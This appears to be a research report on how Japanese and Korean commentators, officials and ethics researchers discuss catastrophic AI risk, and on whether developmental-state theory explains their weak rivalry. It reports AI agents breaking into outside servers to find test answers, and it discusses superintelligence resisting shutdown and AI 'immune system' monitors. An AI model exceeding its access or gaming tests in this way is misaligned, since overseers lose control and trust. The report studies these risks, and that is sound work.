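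## Who warns of catastrophic risk, and how ethics researchers respond

Hardly anyone who commented on Japan's plans for AI law in early 2025 mentioned losing control of AI. A few people in Japan focus on this risk, and many of them belong to one small network of researchers and volunteers. In South Korea, most public warnings about extinction come from foreign scientists quoted in Korean newspapers. Ethics researchers in both countries seem mostly not to have responded.

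### Japan's alignment network

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is a Japanese non-profit that supports research, runs study groups and tries to interest officials and the public in alignment. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, works on AI for scientific research at Keio University and the research institute RIKEN. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (June 2024), Takahashi complained that people in Japan had paid relatively little attention to AI's long-term risks and concentrated on immediate ones such as bias, copyright and false information. He wanted alignment to become a normal part of public discussion, research and policy there within eighteen months.

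ALIGN had about 100 active members in its online workspace at the time. A year later Yusuke Hayashi, one of its directors, put the community at more than 290 in *AIアライメントの新たな地平* (2025), though he may have included inactive members. Many contribute as volunteers. Neither man gave ALIGN's budget, but Hayashi mentioned that one British government project on safe AI had about 11 billion yen. ALIGN's outside advisers are David Dalrymple, of the British agency that runs that project, and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published the 2023 extinction statement.

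Hayashi attributed the lack of interest to the fact that Japan is not even in the race to build AGI. He wrote that only companies and governments that want to build it take alignment seriously. He thought outsiders could still contribute, because OpenAI had relied on outside groups to identify the risks of its models. He also expected the United States and China to align AI with their own interests first. Ethics researchers also ask whose values an AI system serves.

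A few others work on the subject. Tohoku University's Society and AI Research Division combines alignment research with work on rules for living alongside AI. In January 2024, a commentator known as bioshok published *AIのもたらす深刻なリスクとその歴史的背景*, a long Japanese essay on existential risk that identifies loss of control as an increasingly central concern.

Japanese and Korean scientists have been less visible in international campaigns. In October 2025 an international statement called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named two prominent Chinese signatories, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. The full list may well include people from Japan or South Korea, so the article is only slight evidence that scientists there did not sign.

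### Yamakawa's case for partnership

The best-known Japanese argument about catastrophic risk comes from Hiroshi Yamakawa, an ALIGN director who served on the council that wrote the Social Principles. He joined Fujitsu's laboratories in 1992, later founded an AI laboratory at the media company Dwango, and has worked for years on AGI modelled on the brain.

On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a single sentence for people to sign. It declares that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is to let humans, AIs and other intelligences "live in symbiosis and flourish together". The appendix to its announcement lists the neural network theorist Shunichi Amari and the American safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy among the early signatories, and describes the group as coming from AI safety, science fiction and ethics. Yamakawa reported in *The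 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* that more than 170 people had signed by July, and he hoped for thousands.

*The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, from the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, summarises Yamakawa's reasoning. He thinks AI that builds better AI makes superintelligence unavoidable, and that humans will be unable to control it fully. A superintelligent system might push humanity aside because doing so helps it survive, whatever its final goal. But humans also endanger themselves, for instance with nuclear weapons. Friendly AIs could help to manage such technologies, so he concludes that people would be more likely to survive with these AIs than alone.

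He proposed four ways to bring this about:

- **Emergent machine ethics:** techniques that lead AIs to form, by themselves, ethical frameworks favourable to humans.
- **An AI immune system:** AIs that monitor and restrain other AIs that go wrong.
- **A mutual benefit treaty:** an international framework through which humans and AIs defend each other.
- **Resilient human organisations:** decentralised groups, trusted by AIs, that guide a change from human-led to shared and finally AI-led governance.

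One difficulty is how to obtain friendly AIs. A reader of the announcement objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving the alignment problem, since an unaligned system would eventually do something catastrophic. A defender replied that the manifesto implies more spending on alignment, and that Yamakawa doesn't assume coexistence would be equal. The reply is only partly convincing, because the announcement describes humans and AIs pursuing well-being "on equal terms". When someone asked Yamakawa what humans could offer AIs, he suggested the robustness that biological societies have built up over a long time, but a superintelligence could learn from that without keeping people alive.

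Hayashi has offered a mathematical reason to doubt that control will last. He and Takahashi started from a standard definition of an ideal agent's intelligence:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. They argue that a learning agent can approach the maximum only if it also increases its empowerment, roughly the range of outcomes its actions can bring about. Hayashi infers that developers who want AGI must give it more autonomy, which makes it less likely to follow instructions. But the ideal agent is impossible to compute, and whether empowerment leads to disobedience depends on the agent's goals, since an agent with more options could still use them to do what its user asks.

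The immune system is the most practical of the four proposals. At a meeting in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Yamakawa and his colleagues discussed how one agent's misconduct might spread to others faster than people could react. According to Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, they wanted both ethical judgement and simple reflexes, such as shutting down an AI within ten seconds if it uses an abnormal amount of computing power. Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the data science company bitgrit, gave the spread of misinformation as an example of the danger, so the same mechanism would also deal with an everyday harm. The speakers admitted that it would be hard to monitor foreign systems whose workings they cannot see.

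### Tool or partner

Some Japanese researchers object to the idea of symbiosis because they regard AI strictly as a tool. Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher known for his work on shogi, or Japanese chess, answered them at the first meeting. AI surpassed the best shogi players, yet professionals now train with it, and the champion Sota Fujii runs shogi programs on a computer he built himself. Matsubara concluded that something can be both a tool and a partner.

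This leaves out the hard case that Yamakawa is worried about, in which a system could prevent people from switching it off. Fujii's computer has no way to do that.

The disagreement also involves official policy. The Social Principles, which Yamakawa helped to write, treat AI as a tool and hold people responsible for decisions they make with it. When ALIGN set up a group on 1 January 2026 to promote the manifesto, Yamakawa (2026) wrote in *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”* that humanity's ability to use and control AI as a mere tool was changing. His fourth proposal envisages AIs eventually leading governance. If that happened, someone denied a benefit by an AI might have no responsible official to appeal to.

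Ethics advocates therefore have a good reason, unrelated to distraction from present harms, to oppose part of his programme. None of the objections reported from the first meeting was of this kind. The participants listed fear of rapid AI progress, religious ideas about humanity's place in the world, instinctive fear of a superior intelligence, and the position of AI company staff, whose employers officially describe AI as a tool.

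### Advice to argue from engineering

Shoka Kadoi, who later joined discussions at ALIGN, asked about AI safety in Japan on LessWrong, an English-language forum on AI alignment. A New York lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years replied with a hunch that abstract arguments for AI safety would never catch on there.

The lawyer contrasted abstract arguments, which go from a small chance of a very specific disaster to an urgent need to prevent it, with contextual arguments, which go from a large chance of social disruption to an urgent need to gather information. Another contributor had spent a weekend discussing AI risk without meeting anyone who had worked on safety-critical systems such as aircraft or nuclear plants. This contributor thought practical arguments should do well in a country famous for avoiding risk.

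An advocate who took this advice would not open a meeting with a railway company by talking about extinction. She might ask what an AI agent could do with access to the signals, who would notice if it exceeded its instructions, and how quickly staff could cut it off. J-AISI's guide to testing agents includes similar questions, though nothing suggests its staff took the idea from the forum.

The approach should make conflict with ethics researchers less likely, because they also want records, supervision and a way to stop a system. Its drawback is that it may not lead people to hold back a model before anyone can observe the failure, even when that is the right action, because there is no earlier loss of control over a superintelligence to study in the way aircraft engineers study crashes. This is a reason to doubt the lawyer's view that both ways of arguing should lead to similar actions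 if the warnings of extinction are sound.

### Ichikawa's two kinds of risk

Tagui Ichikawa, who wrote the 2025 CSIS white paper on Japan's AI governance, explains the country's policy by distinguishing two kinds of risk. "Real social risks" arise when people use a technology in ways that conflict with shared norms, such as safety and human rights. They accompany every major technology and become visible as it spreads. The other kind is anxiety that today's AI will develop into AGI and threaten humanity's survival. Ichikawa considers this anxiety specific to AI, and typical of the hype just before a technology is widely used.

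Ichikawa argues that anxiety about AGI leads some societies to regulate AI development before harm occurs, and that Japan prefers soft law mainly because it does not share the West's anxiety. Japanese officials deal with real social risks field by field. For example, they changed the road safety rules so that driverless vehicles could use public roads from 2020.

Ichikawa interprets the LDP's 2024 proposal on frontier models as mainly an attempt to protect Japan from criticism for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. This would explain how politicians could propose duties for the most capable models without any Japanese campaign about catastrophe pressing them to.

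Ichikawa calls one kind of risk real and the other an anxiety, which resembles the contrast that English-speaking ethics advocates draw between real harms and speculation. But Ichikawa uses this wording to describe policy and doesn't accuse anyone of distracting the public.

This description of policy was plausible in early 2025 but fits less well now. A criminal who uses AI to attack hospitals violates shared norms and may cause mass harm without AGI. With the planned amendment to the AI Promotion Act, Japanese officials are also discussing the kind of advance duties that Ichikawa found almost nobody discussing. Alarm about losing control of AI grew in 2026, even though more than a billion people were already using the technology.

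### How ethics researchers and officials talk about danger

Arisa Ema, who helped found the ethics committee of Japan's AI society and served with Yamakawa on the 2019 council, approaches disasters differently. In *AI時代の防災と責任*, slides on AI at the national weather agency, she uses a Taiwanese warning system for debris flows, in which mud and rock rush down a slope, to illustrate precision, the share of warnings that prove correct, and recall, the share of real disasters that the system catches.

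Suppose the system issues 20 warnings in a year with ten debris flows, and eight of the warnings are correct. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. Engineers could make it more sensitive and perhaps catch the other two, but this would also cause more false alarms, which waste money and erode public trust. Missed disasters can kill people. Ema argues that society has to choose which errors to tolerate, and that deciding who makes this choice is part of AI governance.

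The same reasoning could apply to extinction. People who want to pause AI accept a high risk of a false alarm to avoid missing one disaster, and their opponents accept the reverse. Ema does not apply the reasoning to extinction in these slides, and one Japanese-language search found no statement of her views on the subject, so it would be wrong to count her as a critic or a supporter of Yamakawa.

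Officials in both countries have mostly discussed catastrophe as a practical problem. Japanese officials framed it as a security issue in a draft amendment, and South Korea's human rights commission framed it as a rights issue when it warned about military AI. The Korean presidential council's task force on superintelligence uses language closer to that of safety advocates, but its job is to add to the national AI plan, not to slow development.

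### The reaction to the agents' break-ins

The incidents of summer 2026 brought loss of control into ordinary news coverage. On 15 September, *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ*, from the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi, described how AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had entered outside systems during tests. The broadcaster's New York bureau chief, who wrote the article, called this a runaway that had already happened. He argued for putting on the brakes now to gain time, but acknowledged that any country that slowed down might lose the race.

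Most other Japanese coverage in these weeks reported on an argument taking place abroad. Taniguchi's *｢AIが私たちを滅ぼす｣著名研究者の警告から始まった『AI開発減速論』の現在地*, in the business magazine Toyo Keizai, presented the case for slower development as a dispute involving the United States, China, Europe and the United Nations. Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that a researcher had left Anthropic and warned that superintelligence would lead to human extinction by the end of the decade. The newspaper had complained a month earlier about weak protection for creators, so it evidently saw no need to choose between the two subjects, though a news report does not establish the party's position.

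The most prominent Japanese person to speak was Masayoshi Son, the founder of the technology investor SoftBank. Constantin (2026) reports in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* that he called superintelligence potentially "super dangerous" at an event in Kyoto on 4 October. The Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 attributed his unusual caution to the recent incidents, but did not quote him making that connection.

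Son is unlikely to support a pause. SoftBank's funds have invested nearly $65 billion in OpenAI, and in the same speech he repeated a forecast that AI and machines would account for at least a fifth of the world economy by 2040. He warned about misuse and asked countries to cooperate.

Korean reporters also treated the break-ins as a serious warning. 윤 and 오 (2026), in *"10년 내 인류 위협" 잇단 경고…'AI 폭군' 출현 대비해야*, described how OpenAI's agents had gained full control of outside servers while looking for the answers to a test. They reported this alongside a case in which Chinese-speaking hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about 50 organisations. They discuss both as part of the fear of runaway AI, although only OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions and people chose the targets in the Claude case. The subheading lists experts' demands for independent tests before release, emergency stops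 and international standards.

Later that month, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that AI that automates AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion" and, in the worst case, extinction. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) describes their proposals, which include inspectors based inside AI companies and the power to pause development, but quotes no Korean researcher. *“AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다”* (김, 2026) does present an opponent, but he is Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company Nvidia, who denied that AI would run out of control. Another article in the same newspaper, Segye Ilbo, reported estimates by Hinton and an Anthropic researcher that put the chance of extinction within ten years at around 10% or more.

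Korean readers therefore saw a dispute between scientists who fear disaster and an executive who sells the chips. Anyone relying on these articles would have little idea that ethics researchers were also part of it.

### Criticism in either direction

An article in the Korean trade publication AI포스트 comes closest to the English-language complaint. In *10년 뒤 멸망하니 적금 깨고, 암 걸려도 AI가 고쳐준다며 줄담배*, 진 (2026) wrote in October about an AI researcher who put the chance of extinction within ten years at 50% and had stopped paying into a pension. The headline also mocks people who chain-smoke because they expect AI to cure cancer. The reporter wanted readers to move past extreme fear and optimism and look calmly at AI's present threats and ethical limits.

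This work gives priority to present problems, as Gebru does, but it criticises enthusiasts as much as pessimists and is about a foreign debate. It does not accuse any Korean organisation of taking money or attention from people AI already harms.

In Japan the complaint appeared in an English-language column about Yamakawa by Catherine Thorbecke, which The Japan Times carried in June 2025. In the version NDTV republished as *Make the robot your colleague not overlord*, she wrote that some of the industry's talk of distant scenarios was meant to distract people from job losses, copyright disputes and broken climate promises. But she evidently did not regard Yamakawa as part of that distraction, since she welcomed his proposal. She also asked governments and universities to pay for independent research on large-scale AI risks.

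Criticism from the safety side is just as mild. Takahashi regretted that Japan had concentrated on immediate risks, but his own map of alignment research includes reducing bias and watermarking AI output, alongside control of more capable future systems. Yamakawa mainly criticized Western safety researchers, who he thinks rely too much on one-sided control. In July 2025 he asked three groups to stop confronting each other, and ethics advocates were not among them. The groups were those who want to control AI, those who trust markets and those who want the state to lead.

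### Cooperation, indifference or small numbers

There is some cooperation in Japan. Takahashi advised on the communications ministry's 2017 principles, and the council of ALIGN's symbiosis group includes specialists in legal philosophy, phenomenology and the sociology of risk. Kadoi recalls that at a symposium celebrating ALIGN's founding, representatives of ALIGN, J-AISI and the AI Governance Association (an industry body) all said they wanted to work together.

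But these people represented academia, government and business. Kadoi's account mentions no creators' association, trade union or privacy campaign, so it shows only that safety researchers get on with officials and companies, which English-speaking critics would find suspicious. A philosopher on ALIGN's council is also a poor substitute for someone who campaigns against discriminatory hiring.

The small number of people warning of catastrophic risk better explains why ethics researchers have been silent about them. The 2023 statements annoyed ethics researchers in the United States and Britain because famous scientists and company heads signed them and governments listened. ALIGN has a few hundred members, many of them volunteers, and it had no seat of its own on the working group that drafted Japan's new duties for AI companies. A voice actor who wants control over recordings of her voice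 gains nothing by attacking ALIGN, because only ministers and AI developers can refuse her that control.

Indifference probably keeps the numbers small. Takahashi complained of it in 2024, and in 2025 Yamakawa's group was still discussing why so few people would sign. The 2026 incidents made the danger more familiar, but none of the coverage described here reports that ALIGN gained members, money or influence as a result. The searches did not specifically cover reactions among Japanese and Korean ethics groups, so they could have missed a dispute that began after July.

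The evidence for South Korea is thinner. Two searches in Korean found no organisation that campaigns mainly on extinction or loss of control, but two searches are far too few to show that none exists. Korean rights groups are well organised and willing to attack opponents by name, so they would probably have responded if a prominent safety campaign had asked the National Assembly to put catastrophe first. There is no evidence so far that any campaign did.

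## Whether the developmental state explains the weak rivalry

The theory of the developmental state, in which the state steers private firms towards growth, explains fairly well how the governments of Japan and South Korea spend money on AI, but explains much less about why ethics and safety advocates would leave each other alone. Both governments want large AI industries and have spent heavily to get them. On this theory, the rivalry may be weak because growth comes first, which leaves critics little to fight over.

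### Johnson, Amsden and Evans on state-led growth

In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, Johnson (1982) studied Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which later became METI. He wrote that because all states intervene in their economies, the useful question is how and why they do it. In a regulatory state such as the United States, officials set the rules of competition and let companies decide what to make. In a developmental state, officials also decide which industries the country should have. For example, an American official might ask whether a merger of two steelmakers would reduce competition, while a MITI official would also have asked how much steel Japan needed. Johnson associated this approach with countries that industrialised late, where the state led the effort.

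Johnson also described a political system in which critics had little standing. Officials drafted almost all legislation and claimed to speak for the national interest, and they dismissed political parties as representing local or selfish interests. Japan had plenty of interest groups, but "no theory of pluralism that legitimates their political activities". In such a system, two campaign groups that argued in public over the government's priorities might both look selfish. But he was writing about the economic ministries and the parties, not about campaigns over technology.

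*Asia's Next Giant* (Amsden, 1992) attributes South Korea's growth to the conditions the government attached to its help. The government lent to big business groups at interest rates below inflation, but it also set them strict performance standards. Amsden contrasts this with Turkey and India, where governments mostly gave subsidies without such conditions. She adds that the South Korean state openly favoured business but still assumed that business interests could differ from society's. A growth-first government may therefore control companies quite firmly when it thinks this will help the economy.

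Evans (1995), in *Embedded Autonomy*, asked how officials could work closely with companies without becoming their servants. He compared the computer industries of South Korea, Brazil and India in the 1970s and 1980s, and attributed South Korea's greater success to ministries that had both independence from individual firms and close ties to industry. He considered both necessary. The ministries recruited officials on merit and offered them long careers, which gave the officials a shared purpose and some independence from any one company's interests. The officials also stayed in constant contact with industry, so they knew what was possible and could rely on firms to carry out plans.

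These contacts were with industrial elites. Evans used Austria and the Indian state of Kerala to explore whether a state could build similar ties with workers and other groups. South Korea had not developed that way, so his account of it has no obvious place for a privacy campaigner.

### Whether the label is out of date

Many scholars think South Korea has changed too much to be called a developmental state. Ahn (2004), in *Globalization and the Transformation of East Asian Developmental States*, argued that businesses no longer had to obey the state once they could raise money on international markets. Lim and Jang, in *Between Neoliberalism and Democracy*, traced changes since the early 1990s in the Korean state, the banks and the chaebol (large family-controlled conglomerates). *The Adaptive Developmental State in East Asia* describes pressures that affected the whole region, including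 democracy, stricter trade rules and the loss of cheap labour as an advantage. Johnson himself thought that Japan began moving towards a more regulatory approach in the 1970s.

*Transformation of the South Korean State* is more cautious. It accepts that globalisation weakened the conditions on which the developmental state depended, but doubts that the 1997 financial crisis ended state intervention.

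Writers on AI also disagree about whether the term "developmental state" fits. Buzna (2026), in *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, finds classic features of the developmental state in both countries' AI strategies, such as close coordination with industry and a constant push towards more valuable products. *From Developmental State to Platform State*, a research note on Korean AI policy, instead uses a new term, "platform state", for a state that supplies data, computing power and standards for private firms to build on, and lets them try out products under relaxed rules.

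The answer depends on which part of the developmental state theory matters. The Korean government can no longer control large companies through credit, but it still sets national goals and pays companies to pursue them. AI may even have restored some of its leverage. Kim (2026) writes in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* that the government is financing computing infrastructure and AI models on a scale that private capital could not sustain alone. National goals and close ties with industry are the parts of the theory most likely to affect critics, so the theory is worth testing even if the label no longer fits perfectly.

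### Four steps from growth to a weak rivalry

Johnson, Amsden and Evans did not set out to explain how critics of a technology treat each other. But their ideas suggest a path from industrial policy to a weak rivalry:

1. The government makes catching up in AI a national goal and judges other policies by whether they help.
2. Officials describe risk mainly as an obstacle to adoption, because people who distrust AI won't use it.
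3. Ministries consult critics in committees, where a critic can hope to win a sentence in a guideline without going to the newspapers.
4. Ethics and safety advocates gain little by attacking each other in public, so they rarely do it.

If this is right, several other things should be true, and each of them could turn out to be false.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Governments set industrial targets for AI and attach conditions to public money | Small sums, or money without conditions |
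| Strategy documents treat risk mainly as a brake on adoption | Officials accept slower adoption to prevent harm |
| Critics whom ministries consult quarrel less than critics whom they leave out | Excluded critics don't attack each other either |
| Rivalry is also weak under other governments that put AI growth first | Advocates quarrel openly under such governments |
| Governments avoid binding duties that could slow AI down | They propose penalties |

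### Public money and the race for third place

Both governments have spent money. Buzna gives the largest totals, and *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025) describes the smaller Korean programmes. The Japanese figure for robotics comes from the LDP (自民党) white paper of May 2026. Some of the programmes may overlap.

| Country | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Data centres, supercomputers and chip manufacturing (2024) | $65 billion |
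| Japan | A general AI model for robots and other machines (fiscal 2026) | 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) |
| South Korea | Investment, loans, tax incentives and risk-sharing for AI | $22.6 billion |
| South Korea | AI chips and the training of 7,000 chip experts (2022) | $786 million over five years |
| South Korea | A national team to build a Korean language model (2025) | More than $700 million |

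South Korea is also building a state-owned national computing centre. Evans found that states did badly when they competed with private firms to make computers, but he praised South Korea's communications ministry for its work on telephone networks. A public computing centre is more like a telephone network, because companies can use it to build their own products.

Both governments have set ranking goals too. According to Lee, the Korean government aimed in its 2019 AI strategy to make the country third in the world for digital competitiveness by 2030. Japan's government plans to declare that it wants Japan to be the leading AI nation after the United States and China. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), a Jiji Press report of 25 November, says the goal will appear in the country's three main national security documents, which the government is due to revise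 by the end of the year. The two countries are therefore competing for much the same rank, although Korea's goal covers digital technology in general.

These are the kind of goals Johnson had in mind, since they concern which industries a country should have and not only how companies should compete. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, likewise concludes that both governments' national strategies depend on building AI at home.

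The discipline that Amsden described is less evident. The LDP wants the Japanese robotics project to match the world's top models on an international performance index by 2027, but its recommendation includes no consequence for a company that falls short. Kim reports that in South Korea, private companies and foreign technology largely run what the public pays for, and that it is unclear what rights the public will keep. The evidence therefore supports the first prediction on goals and money but leaves it doubtful on conditions.

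### How strategy documents describe risk

Officials in both countries often describe risk as the developmental-state theory predicts. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* calls for promoting innovation and addressing risks at the same time, then warns that Japan is behind in AI technology, industry and use. It cites a Stanford ranking that put the country ninth. The LDP wants to turn trust into a competitive advantage.

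Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama state the idea more bluntly in a review summarised in KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (October 2026). They think Japan's problem is urgent because of what the country loses when people don't use AI, not because of the risks when they do. They also think voluntary guidelines work there partly because ministries and organised business coordinate closely, much as Evans would expect.

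Safety and fairness can be treated as means to AI adoption even when they lead to more rules. An article in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, commenting on an index of national AI policies from the American advocacy group CAIDP, praises both governments for rejecting the technology companies' claim that regulation and innovation are opposed. Its reason is that AI cannot spread through an economy while citizens are uneasy about it.

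Growth-first policy can also produce strict rules. ITIF's *From Fast Follower to Innovation Leader* (2025) calls South Korea's regulatory environment uniquely restrictive and traces this to the decades when the country was catching up. Officials could study industries that already existed abroad, list what companies were permitted to do and guide them along a proven route. The same habits now hinder companies that want to try something new. Buzna makes a similar complaint about South Korea's privacy law, which he partly blames for the country's fall in a digital competitiveness ranking in 2025.

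The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry blog, describes South Korea's approach to AI regulation as the most expansive in the region, while Japan relies on existing law for specific harms. Both states put growth first yet regulate very differently, so developmental state theory leaves much of the content of their laws unexplained.

South Korea has also acted quickly against a present harm. In September 2024, after students shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew, most of them underage girls, the National Assembly made it a crime even to view such images. Offenders face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won. Lee reports 474 arrests for deepfake sex crimes between January and October that year. But this law punishes individuals and puts no new duty on AI developers, so it places very little burden on the industry.

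A better test is whether a government will protect people when doing so slows the industry down. Lee reports that in 2025 companies, legislators and the science ministry all argued that South Korea was at a critical moment and should concentrate on developing AI, and critics wanted to postpone the AI Basic Act until January 2029. The Act took effect on time, but the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. This result fits a state that puts growth first but doesn't ignore everything else.

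### Who gets to advise

Evans' own work reveals a weakness in the third step of the path. He found close ties between officials and industrialists, so his theory predicts that policymaking will include companies but not critics.

The LDP's list of hearings fits his description better than the proposed path does. Its AI committee held 26 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, on subjects including AI and digital currencies. Speakers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NTT, Palantir, TikTok and Visa. Groups worried about AI copies of people's voices appeared once, at a session on creative work. The list includes no trade union and no organisation that campaigns on privacy or discrimination. For its session on employment, the committee invited an economist and the labour ministry.

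Koichi Takahashi, who chairs Japan's alignment network, was also on the list, but he spoke at a session on data centres. He may still have raised long-term risks there. The list is only indirect evidence about official consultation, because the committee belongs to a party and not a ministry. But the party has governed for most of the past seventy years, and its proposals often become policy.

The voice groups did gain something from the LDP, which asked ministries to publicise that imitating a performer's voice without permission can infringe existing rights, and to keep discussing whether Japan needs a new law. The party also wrote that if people remained stuck in a simple conflict between copyright holders and AI companies, both industries would hollow out faster. A governing party was treating a public dispute as economically harmful in itself, which is about as close as the evidence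 comes to supporting the developmental-state explanation. But that dispute was between creators and companies, and neither side was concerned with extinction risk.

In South Korea the third step mostly fails. Rights groups are often outside the process and campaign loudly against the government. This fits Evans's view that a successful developmental state creates its own opponents. In March 1989, six thousand workers on the Seoul subway, one of the state's proudest achievements, went on strike. The police detained more than 2,300 of them and broke the strike within days, but labour unrest continued. South Korea lost over 18 million working days to strikes in the last three years of the decade, almost two hundred times as many as in the first three.

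The wish to keep seats on consultative committees probably doesn't explain why ethics advocates seldom attack safety advocates. Korean ethics advocates have fewer seats to protect than Japanese ones and are more willing to attack the government, but they don't seem to attack safety advocates any more than the Japanese do.

### The same ambitions in the United States and Britain

The main difficulty for the theory is explaining how a government's focus on growth would keep ethics and safety advocates from clashing. Such a government has a motive to weaken regulation, but it has no obvious way to stop a privacy campaigner from accusing an alignment researcher of exaggeration. It also has little reason to try, since a divided opposition would suit it better.

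A defender of the theory could suggest two mechanisms. The first is that a growth-first state gives ethics and safety advocates so little money and legal protection that neither group has anything to take from the other. This is possible, but scarcity could just as easily make them compete harder. If this explanation is right, a rivalry should develop as J-AISI's budget grows.

The second explanation is that the developmental state gives ethics and safety advocates a common opponent. Korean rights groups say the AI Basic Act fails the people it should protect, and they blame industrial policy. A safety advocate who wanted stricter limits on powerful models would have to fight the ministry behind that policy. This explanation is more convincing than the first because it fits what the groups themselves have written. But elsewhere, a shared opponent has not been enough to keep the two camps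 from clashing.

The American and British governments also want to lead in AI. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and the LDP describes the United States as speeding up both investment and deregulation. In January 2025 the British government adopted a plan to expand public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. Ethics and safety advocates in these countries criticise each other even though their governments and companies want faster development. Critics such as Gebru were still repeating their objections in the autumn of 2026, after these plans appeared, which suggests that an official emphasis on growth does not quieten such disputes.

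Under Johnson's distinction, the United States can be ambitious about AI without being a developmental state, because its companies choose the direction and its government mostly removes obstacles. On this view, rivalry between critics depends less on a country's ambition than on who leads. The difference is real, but it doesn't explain why critics would argue with each other when companies lead and not when officials do. None of the three classic accounts explains this either.

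### Security as a reason for penalties

Japan's turn to penalties seems to contradict another prediction. Wang and Yokoyama warned that a law written to promote AI might make later regulation harder, and that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare but very damaging events. About a month after KeAi Publishing's summary appeared, a government working group proposed binding duties for providers of the most capable models.

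The best reply is that such duties can serve growth. The LDP based its case for stronger powers partly on two disclosures by Anthropic. In November 2025 the company said it had stopped a large espionage campaign carried out mostly by AI. In April 2026 it withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find many unknown software flaws. The LDP concluded that Japan could not become an "AI-driven state" without much better cyber defences. It also worried that Japan would know less than the United States, Europe or China in an emergency, and asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that ignored official requests.

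South Korea has similar reasons to favour rules against catastrophic AI misuse. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* cites a Google report that more than 57 state-backed hacking groups, including some from North Korea, were using AI to improve their cyberattacks and information operations. A successful attack on a power grid or a bank would damage the economy as well as national security, so a growth-first government can support such rules without changing its priorities.

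Such rules also place a fairly small burden on domestic companies. American companies make the most capable models, so Japan's duties would fall mainly on them, while Japanese manufacturers that use AI would gain some protection. Amsden's point about discipline also applies, because a state that supports business may still control particular companies to benefit the wider economy. Japan's government plans to put its new ranking goal in its security documents, which suggests that officials no longer sharply separate the two aims.

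The state's concern for growth and security is a good explanation of why Japan's first penalties under its AI law would target cyberattacks and weapons rather than biased hiring. It explains that choice better than a theory in which growth always means less regulation. But it makes the weak rivalry harder to understand, because the same choice gives ethics advocates a stronger reason to resent the attention that safety receives. If they do complain, the state's priorities will have contributed to the conflict.

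## Other explanations and how well each fits

Industrial policy doesn't explain why ethics and safety advocates in Japan and South Korea so rarely attack each other. Five other possible explanations are public opinion, advisory committees, the small number of AI laboratories and safety campaigners, a shrinking workforce, and culture. A good explanation should also fit the facts that Korean rights groups campaign harder than Japanese ones and that Japan's government turned towards binding rules on severe risk in 2026. A cause that both countries share can't explain the difference between their rights groups, and because Japan's government changed course within a year, a cause that has been constant for decades can't explain that shift by itself.

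### Public opinion

People in both countries may be relaxed about AI. If few people are worried, advocates gain little by competing for public attention.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the most detailed comparison, a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Pew asked people how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds results from the polling company Ipsos. One survey asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Another, conducted with Google, asked them to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation.

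| Answer | Japan | South Korea | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, 2025) | 28% | 16% | 50% | 39% |
| Equally concerned and excited (Pew, 2025) | 55% | 61% | 38% | 46% |
| More excited than concerned (Pew, 2025) | 16% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| A lot of or some trust in own country to regulate AI (Pew, 2025) | 41% | 55% | 44% | 57% |
| Trust in own government to regulate AI (Ipsos, 2025) | 32% | 46% | 31% | 39% |
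| Advances matter more than protecting industries (Ipsos and Google) | 67% | 70% | 53% | 54% |

Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States, an average of about 1,200 per country, and used phone interviews in Japan and South Korea. At that sample size, chance would move a result by roughly three percentage points, so the gap in concern between the two countries is real. The Ipsos survey on trust covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, an average of under 800 per country.

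South Koreans were the least worried about AI in Pew's survey, and their enthusiasm seems to have lasted. Ipsos (2026) found that 74% of them were excited about AI, compared with 36% of Australians. Japanese respondents were also less worried than Americans or Britons, but they had little trust in their government, and in the 2025 Ipsos survey only Americans had less. Pew found more trust in Japan, perhaps because it worded the question differently, and a fifth of its Japanese respondents said they weren't sure.

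Low public awareness of AI does not explain the lack of clashes between advocates in Japan, where 53% of respondents had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in the 25 countries Pew surveyed. In South Korea only 21% had heard a lot, but they were about twice as likely to be mainly excited about AI as those who had heard a little (39% against 19%).

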